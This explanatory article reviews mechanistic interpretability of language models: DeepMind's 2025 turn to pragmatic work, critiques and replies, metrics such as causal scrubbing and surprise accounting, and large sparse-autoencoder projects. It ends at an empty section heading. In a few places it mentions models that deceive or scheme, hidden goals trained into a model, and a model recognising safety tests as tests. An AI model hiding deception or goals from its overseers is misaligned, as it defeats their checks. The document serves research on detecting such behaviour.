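# How far circuit-level interpretability has come on frontier language models

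## The goal of full reverse-engineering and the claim that it is not working

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering, which means turning what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. A training procedure produces those algorithms by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the network predicts text well, so there is no human-written source code for them.

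Researchers differ in how much of a network they hope to explain. Ambitious interpretability aims to explain a network's mechanisms completely or almost completely. Pragmatic interpretability uses a model's internals, or any simpler method, to solve a chosen task, and accepts partial understanding. In December 2025, one of the field's leading teams gave up ambitious interpretability as its main goal, and researchers began to dispute openly whether the approach was making progress.

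### What there is to explain

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads carry information between tokens: at each position a head computes how much weight to give each position up to that point, and adds in a transformed mix of the vectors there. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, a typical layer does this to the vector x at a given position:

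x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + W_out · σ(W_in · x′)

W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that maps most negative numbers to roughly zero. The entries of σ(W_in · x′) are the activations of the layer's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Anyone who has the weights can print every one of these numbers, but it is hard to say what they represent. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, rather than to one concept each as early researchers had hoped. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that represent something a person can name. The usual explanation for the mixed responses is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons,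 so the features overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), a lay overview, gives a toy example with three neurons, where 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Superposition is possible on a large scale because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, though features stored this way interfere with one another.

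A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together produce a particular behavior. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The standard test of a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing a part, or replacing its activity with an average, and seeing what changes. If the circuit is right, ablating it should destroy the behavior, and ablating everything else should leave the behavior intact.

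A complete explanation of a language model would be far more than a collection of such circuits. It would identify every feature and account for every connection that matters, so that a person could predict what the model would do on text nobody has tried. This completeness made the idea attractive for safety, because researchers who understood an entire model could rule out that it was deceiving them. They could not do so with an explanation of 95 percent of the computation, since the other 5 percent might contain the deception.

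Few people in the field thought full reverse-engineering was close. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) catalogued what remained unsolved. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and David Bau of Northeastern University, who by the end of that year were publicly disagreeing about what to do next.

### DeepMind's change of course

Nanda runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to pragmatic work. The progress of ambitious research, their own included, had disappointed them, and near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". They gave these reasons:

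- Superposition, above all across layers. A network can spread a feature over several layers, so that taking any one layer apart does not recover it.
- Dictionary error. The main tool against superposition is dictionary learning, in which researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. The rewritten version never quite matches the original, and the team saw no sign that the gap would close. Larger dictionaries turn up new concepts that had been sitting in the error, so the error is more than interference from overlapping features.
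- Self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a network, later parts often make up for it, and the experiment gives no clean reading of what the ablated part did.
- Agentic behavior. Current models sample long chains of thought, converse over many turns and call outside tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complex.
- The cost of inherently interpretable models. Some researchers build networks to be simple from the start. Nanda and colleagues granted some progress there but saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models.

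Of these reasons, dictionary error and self-repair are experimental findings that other groups can check, while the point about cost is a forecast. The point about agents is that what needs explaining has changed, so a method could improve every year and still fall further behind the models it is meant to explain.

In a footnote, the team suggested a possible explanation for the pattern. Networks may have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. On this view, interpretability has succeeded on the legible part and made little progress on the rest. If that is right, researchers should keep finding partial explanations at a decent rate but no complete ones. The team said that its change of course does not depend on this explanation.

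The team's case against pursuing full reverse-engineering depends mostly on the appeal of the alternative. They now pick a stepping-stone problem on the way to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), find a task on today's models with an objective result, and try the simplest method first. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting a single vector made the model less likely to treat a safety test as a test. They want research to produce benefits within about ten years, and put particular weight on the next two to five. Their case also draws on a bad experience in 2024, when they spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders and improved their results on the standard measures of error, but could not say how useful the improvement was.

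The post does not claim that every ambitious approach has stalled. It reports "genuine partial progress", including findings that models sometimes plan ahead and keep track of which people and things they know facts about. It leaves open whether ambitious goals could be reached with more time and investment. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and denies that the work is useless or should stop. Its advice is for the next researcher to join the field, who it argues will do more good on other work.

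Nanda was blunter in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post. He called the pursuit of near-complete understanding "basically fucking useless", though he was talking about the Sonnet 4.5 problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, used the phrase "probably dead" to summarize Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision. In the interview, Nanda describes himself as a convert to probes, simple classifiers that pick out one concept from a model's activations, and asks for a portfolio of methods.

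### The stronger claim

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was much harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2025. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in an essay for more interpretability research and predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", that none of its celebrated findings had "stood the test of time", and that strategists should "assume it will not work out". He would still allow some exploration, but with fewer resources.

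People sometimes summarize Hendrycks's view as the claim that no ambitious route has gained traction. "Traction" is not his word, but it is useful if it means measurable progress on a route that gives reason to expect more with further effort. Hendrycks comes close to denying that there has been any.

Part of Hendrycks's argument is theoretical, since he doubts that a model whose weights fill terabytes has an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The rest is a list of disappointing results. In one 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when the researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. That is strong evidence against saliency maps, but they were never meant to recover a network's algorithm. Two other results are more relevant. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language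 model BERT with a convincing pattern of response, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks favors a rival approach that he helped develop, representation engineering, which works from the top down on patterns of activity across many neurons.

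He repeated his judgment in a comment under the DeepMind post. He thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems for this reason, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

"Roughly nonexistent" seems too strong. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford lists practical gains from the field. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to build a state-of-the-art image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) led to better state space models, a rival architecture. These gains show that interpretability has produced something useful, but they came from partial understanding and don't show whether anyone is nearer to a complete explanation.

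### The replies

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which makes two arguments for wanting full understanding. The first is that a model's outward behavior often fits several hypotheses, for instance about whether it is scheming, and a mechanistic account could distinguish between them, much as a debugger helps a programmer who has been guessing from printed output. The second is that future systems will probably be very different from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

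Gao also claimed progress. The 2022 circuit for the Mary-and-John task contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left the MLP layers unexplained. His team's weight-sparse models, trained from scratch to have few connections, yield circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviors of roughly similar complexity. He conceded that it is awkward to compare an existing model with one built to be interpretable. His next target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, which he hopes would teach researchers how to get to GPT-2. He allowed that full understanding "might not even be possible" and presented the goal as a big bet with a big payoff. He added under the post that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

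Gao and Nanda disagree less about the facts than the titles of their posts suggest. Neither thinks a complete explanation of a frontier model is near. They disagree mainly about what should count as evidence of progress. Nanda's team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, and it distrusts findings from very small models because they may be quirks that do not carry over. Gao's plan relies on very small models, and he would measure progress by how simple and faithful the explanations are.

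One commenter pressed Gao on what "fully understand" could mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about the system, the commenter thought it unattainable, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. Unlimited time to look things up does not help much, since a sure answer still requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it. And if the goal is only to find more robust explanations than pragmatic methods provide, it is no longer clear why it should be called ambitious. This is a good objection to the goal as Gao states it, but a weaker one to the research, most of which the commenter wanted to continue. Another commenter defended the long view, arguing that an agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor added, even if its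 results look very limited now.

Bau (2025) replied differently in *In Defense of Curiosity*, adapted from a NeurIPS workshop talk, which compared the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. Spectacles were a pragmatic and enormously valuable use of good glass. Galileo then pointed a telescope at the sky for no practical purpose and changed astronomy. Machines that reason give science a second example of intelligence, one that researchers can take apart, and Bau thinks they should study it even when no application is in sight. When a reader objected that Galileo was pursuing the great question of his day and was not idly curious, Bau agreed and revised the text.

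This is a defense of a motive, and it offers little evidence about whether any particular route is advancing. It also contradicts the DeepMind team less than it first appears to, because Nanda and colleagues had already accepted that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. They think too much of the field is doing so at present.

### Positions in 2026

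The companies' work in 2026 does not fit neatly into either camp. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, set a long-term aim of using its understanding of models to shape their training, and said it was "not attached to any individual technique". Its technology chief, Dan Balsam, predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that different parts of a network would need different tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. A verbalizer is itself a black box, so it can be very useful without bringing a complete explanation any closer.

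In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had earlier worked on interpretability at OpenAI, argued that the field had misread its founding evidence. He claims that neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts mostly have one central meaning with related offshoots, and that superposition is not the main cause of the apparent mixing. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is about 90 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), which warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

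Some OpenAI employees greeted this as a historic moment. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and one second-hand account includes Gao among them. Nanda's doubt, according to Hindustan Times, is that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may play another role in combination with others. If Cammarata's numbers hold up, they weaken the first reason on DeepMind's list. Self-repair and the complexity of agents would remain obstacles, and researchers would still have to explain how millions of interpretable neurons act together.

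Much of the disagreement conflates how far an approach is from a complete explanation with whether it is making progress. Gao himself says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far, while scores on weaker measures are rising. An approach can make progress even though it falls short of its goal and may never reach it. Its scores can also improve for months without anyone being able to say that it has made progress, which is roughly how Nanda's team came to see its own work in the first half of 2024.

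## What would count as progress

During 2024, Nanda's team improved their scores on loss recovered, the usual metric for sparse autoencoders. Other researchers have proposed metrics that reward different things, so an approach can improve on one without improving on another.

### Reconstruction

A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Researchers usually give it in nats: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower is better. To score a sparse autoencoder, they run the model three times on the same text: once untouched, once with the activations at one point set to zero, and once with the dictionary's rewritten activations spliced in at that point. Then:

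loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a dictionary scores 0 percent if it always outputs zeros and 100 percent if it reproduces its input perfectly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this formula, applying it to 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens each.

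Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50 nats, and zeroing one layer's activations raises it to 10.50. Replacing those activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them gives a loss of 2.74, so the dictionary has recovered 7.76 of the 8.00 nats, or 97 percent. But if a smaller model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.74, the missing 3 percent is as large as the larger model's entire improvement from ten times the compute.

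The percentage of loss recovered can be misleading because the baseline is a model with its residual stream zeroed, which performs so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made this point in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) about their own dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues consider the compute figure the more natural measure.

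Open models show a similar pattern. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports losses for Pythia, a family of models of different sizes. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.97 nats, which rises to 3.20 with a standard sparse autoencoder spliced in. That is slightly worse than the 3.19 of the unmodified 1.4-billion-parameter model, which is about a fifth the size. The paper's modified autoencoder lowers the larger model's loss only to 3.18.

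Converting the score into compute makes it easier to interpret, but it still measures how accurately a dictionary reproduces activations, and an accurate reproduction may not be intelligible. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing, because it would have an entry for every possible activation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, therefore treats the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for judging them.

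### Three criteria for a circuit

Reconstruction scores apply to representations. For circuits, the standard criteria come from the study of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured performance by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Write F(M) for the performance of the whole model and F(C) for its performance with everything outside the circuit C ablated. They then asked for three properties:

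- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model still match after the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
- Minimality: every part does some work. For each part v there is a set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

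Completeness matters because networks contain redundant circuits. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running in parallel, and either one is enough to produce a behavior. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful account of the behavior. She would expect removing that circuit to stop the behavior, but the other circuit would still produce it.

The full model scored 3.56 on the task, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, making it 87 percent faithful. A full test of completeness requires trying every subset of the circuit, and there are exponentially many. Random subsets and whole classes of attention heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's score. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit without the backup heads, which came within 0.1 of the full model on faithfulness. Faithfulness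 alone could not show that this circuit was incomplete, but tests on random subsets did.

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that information itself. In its work on weight-sparse models, Gao's team averages over the entire pretraining distribution, which is a somewhat harder test. Rewording the prompts can also change the score, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found for this same task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tries to make such judgments more rigorous by turning similar criteria into formal statistical tests, which it applies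 to six published circuits.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter. It doesn't test what a researcher says those parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety nonprofit published in 2022, tests both at once. The procedure is:

1. Draw the model as a graph of computations. Draw the hypothesis as a second, usually simpler graph, and match each of its nodes to a part of the model.
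2. Pick an input at random and start from the model's output, working backward.
3. Wherever the hypothesis gives a part a meaning, replace its activation with one from another randomly chosen input for which that meaning has the same value. Do the same in turn for everything that feeds into it.
4. Wherever the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, replace its activation with one from any random input.
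5. Repeat over many inputs and compare the scrubbed model's average performance with the original's.

Redwood's example is a small model that takes several numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so replacing A's activation on one with its activation on the other should not hurt performance. If it does, A was doing more than that check. Under the hypothesis, the third number is irrelevant, so any value can replace it.

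Redwood tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two versions of the explanation, each combining two claims, recovered 88 and 84 percent of the model's performance. A version combining all three claims recovered 72 percent. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail, so a vague explanation can outscore a detailed one. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35 percent. After several amendments, it recovered 86 percent.

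An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The test cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also score an explanation too highly if the explanation leaves out parts of the model that work against the behavior, because scrubbing those parts improves performance. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever the detail would change the score most.

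A few months later, one of the authors wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the percentages. He could not say whether a score of 50 percent meant an explanation was mostly right but missing some small factors, or basically wrong. He now wanted to use the score to search for explanations, then judge those explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later retrospective, an author speaking only for himself said the method was important in convincing the team to stop working on interpretability. He suggested that few others had built on it partly because it makes people's explanations look bad.

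### Gao's stricter measures

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two kinds of measure. For features, a researcher writes a description of when a feature is active, simulates its activations from that description alone, and substitutes the simulated values for the real ones in the model. If the model performs as well as before, the description was good. Loss recovered doesn't test the description this way, because the substituted values come from a dictionary that computes them from the real activations. For circuits, Gao wants researchers to show, by causal scrubbing or a successor, that the parts they name are necessary and sufficient.

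The feature test is hard partly because explanations tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored highly on an earlier automated measure because it covers every case where the feature is active, but it also covers a great many where the feature is inactive. Activations simulated from that explanation would put all those false positives into the model.

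Every current method scores zero on the strongest measures, so Gao counts moving the field from weaker measures to stronger ones as progress. That is reasonable, but it makes progress hard to track. Methods that all score zero can't be ranked, and a team that adopts a harder test may publish a result that looks no better than last year's. Gao recognizes this incentive problem and wants the field to give more credit for rigor.

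### Estimates and surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, defines explanation in a way that doesn't depend on what a person finds understandable. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, explaining a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its weights rather than generalized from sampled outputs. For example, a crude mechanistic estimate for a model that picks one of ten numbers is 10 percent accuracy, which requires no look inside the model. Better estimates use more of the model's structure.

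ARC's practical test compares a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy with one from random sampling, which runs the model on n random inputs and takes the fraction it gets right. If the true accuracy is p, the sampling estimate has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, 10,000 inputs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method passes if it does at least as well with the same amount of computation, averaged over many models so that a lucky guess does not count. So far ARC has managed this only for very small networks.

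This test has a clear pass mark, which most of the others lack. It would matter most for rare behavior, since 10,000 samples will probably contain no instance of something that happens once in a million runs. But an algorithm could pass it without any person learning how the model works. ARC acknowledges this, calling its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability.

Its second test, surprise accounting, does say when an explanation is finished. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it as a sum, measured in bits:

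total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The explanation's own surprise counts the things that had to work out for no apparent reason, at one bit for each even-odds coincidence. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the TRUE output for each of the 256 possible inputs is a coincidence, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The total is then about 107.25. A pattern in the placement of the NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes almost exactly as many from the remaining surprise, for a total of 107.17. A matching pattern of ANDs and ORs adds 7 more bits to the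 explanation. With both patterns, the bottom half of the circuit is clearly the exact negation of the top half, so their OR must be TRUE. No surprise remains beyond the explanation's own, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select it. A lookup table is therefore an acceptable explanation of memorized facts if nothing shorter exists. These bits are hard to count. ARC can itemize about 40 bits for a network with ten parameters, but says only that the total "plausibly" matches the optimization. For a large language model, the obvious upper limit is the number of bits in the weights, and an explanation that long would be useless to a reader.

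### Payoff on a task

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rejects approximation error as a goal and judges even ambitious work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the team that it had moved closer to its "North Star", the stepping-stone problem it wants to solve. For example, the North Star might be finding hidden goals in future systems, and the proxy task might be finding a goal that other researchers deliberately trained into a current model.

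Proxies can also mislead, and the team warns against optimizing them too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A weakness of the hidden-goal exercise is that the researchers received a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search, and the researchers might have succeeded without understanding much about the model.

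The main objection is that researchers cannot predict how basic science will be useful. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before working out their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. The post's answer is that a proxy task need not be an application. A researcher with a hypothesis about a model can test any falsifiable prediction that follows from it. The prediction should be about the model's behavior, since a claim phrased only in terms of features and circuits is weaker evidence.

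Wang and colleagues had already done something like this in 2022. Their circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice, so they expected errors when both names did. They tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the couple's trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. In a control where the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

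The post's answer works as a standard of evidence, since Newton could say where a planet would be next month even though he could not have foreseen the uses of mechanics. It is less convincing as advice on what to study. The DeepMind team still wants the phenomenon to connect to a safety goal, and its suggested limit of about two weeks for open-ended exploration, even with extensions, would rule out much basic science. The criterion is also close to a definition that people on both sides had signed. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals.

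### Level and trend

Each of these measures can show how much a method explains now and how that changes as people put in more work. Claims about traction are about the change, but a rising score is good evidence for an approach only if the test has stayed the same and nothing else has got worse. In Redwood's experiment, the score fell from 88 to 72 percent because the researchers claimed more about the model, and a team could raise it again by claiming less.

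Short periods with little improvement in the score are also hard to interpret. In ARC's logic circuit, noticing the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total score by less than a tenth of a bit, but the next step lowered it by more than 80 bits. Someone watching only the score would have seen no reason to continue after the NOT gates. An approach that is really stuck would look the same, though, so the possibility of a breakthrough can't justify continuing indefinitely without improvement.

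No single yardstick settles the matter, so it makes sense to put five questions to each route:

- How much of the model's behavior does the explanation cover? One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small is a tiny share, however well researchers explain it.
- How faithful is it to the computation that the model performs, and how severe was the test?
- How large is the explanation? An accurate account with millions of parts may be beyond anyone's ability to use.
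- How does the cost grow with the model? Checking cases one by one works for ARC's smallest network, but the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.
- Has it correctly predicted something about the model that nobody had already observed?

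## Sparse dictionaries trained on large models

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, individual neurons are the wrong units to analyze, and researchers need another way to break down its activations. The method they have taken furthest on large models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns from a language model's activations alone, so researchers don't have to choose in advance which concepts to look for.

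### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time its medium-sized commercial model. It handles one activation vector at a time:

1. The researchers run the language model on ordinary text and record the vector x at one point, such as the residual stream halfway through the layers.
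2. An encoder computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary. For feature i this is fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
3. A decoder assigns each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over many vectors.

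The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature and so drives most strengths to exactly zero. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise avoid it without changing the output, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. On average, fewer than 300 of Anthropic's features were active on a given token. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active.

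The penalty also makes features come out too weak, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a vector contains one feature, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when the estimated strength f is a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only its first term. Google DeepMind uses JumpReLU, which zeroes any strength below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and penalizes the number of active features, whatever their strength.

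### The large projects

In 2023 Anthropic used the method on a single-layer transformer, but nobody knew whether it would work on a commercial model. In May 2024 the company published three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

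OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 followed in June, with 16 million features, of which only 7 percent were dead. To keep features alive, Gao and colleagues initialized each feature's encoder weights to match its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining reconstruction error. Without such measures, they found that up to 90 percent of features died. OpenAI therefore had more working features than Anthropic from a dictionary half the size. Still, when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's original activations, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

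Some of Anthropic's features were abstract. One was active on errors in code, including misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid input to a function, but not on a typo in English prose. Another was active on functions that perform addition, even if they only called another function to do it. When the team forced features like these to extreme values, the model's output usually changed to match. Many features also responded to images of the concepts they represented, although the team had trained the dictionaries on text alone.

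Of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, 82 percent did not closely match any neuron in an earlier layer (no correlation exceeded 0.3). The team also inspected 50 random neurons by hand and found that these typically responded to several unrelated contexts, though Cammarata disputed this impression of neurons in 2026. OpenAI was more reserved about its own results, acknowledging in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that many of the features were active with no clear pattern.

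The main public releases since then cover many more layers, with smaller dictionaries at each:

| Published | Language model | Where in the model | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27 billion parameters | Three points in every layer | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers |
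| May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 30 billion parameters | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The Gemma dictionaries belong to Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in the same month that Nanda's team announced its change of course. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that wider dictionaries and more active features reduced the error without making the features much harder to interpret. Splicing in a dictionary did more damage in the residual stream than at the output of an MLP or attention layer, which makes sense because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written. The team, which includes Nanda, also wrote that it was now less excited about designing new kinds of dictionary than about using dictionaries for large-scale circuit analysis and real-world tasks.

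Alibaba released the Qwen dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For the 27-billion-parameter model, each dictionary has about 80,000 features. That makes about 5 million features across all 64 layers, a third as many as in OpenAI's dictionary for a single layer of GPT-4.

Much larger open models have dictionaries too. The startup Goodfire released one for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*) and two for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which it called the first public ones for any model of that scale. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a still larger model from Moonshot AI, Goodfire collected one layer's activations over 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second, the collection would have taken about a year. Smaller efforts have become routine, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries,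 lists some for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under the names of individual researchers.

### How much a dictionary covers

Anthropic tested coverage by checking for features that represented things Claude 3 Sonnet knew about. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. For each concept, the team gave the model a prompt, took the five features most active on the last token, had Claude write an explanation of each, and asked a person whether any explanation was specific to that concept. The 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

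Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. With 12 million working features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion working features to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

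A reconstruction can preserve information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State together specify New York City. The London result therefore understates how much the dictionary captures. It is still a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of named parts, because a reader who looked only for a feature labeled with the borough would miss the information about it.

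Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and said this would be untenable. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that fully mapping a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features.

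Training compute rises so fast because it depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute grows as the square of that number. A dictionary a hundred times as large would take ten thousand times as much compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the text needed for training to converge grew as the 0.65 power of dictionary size. At that rate, the same hundredfold increase would take about 2,000 times as much compute. They warned that this trend must break at some point, since each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

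Both companies suggested reducing the computation with a mixture of experts, in which each input uses only part of the dictionary. Each step could then take much less computation, but this alone would not reduce the amount of text needed to see rare concepts.

### Error that remains

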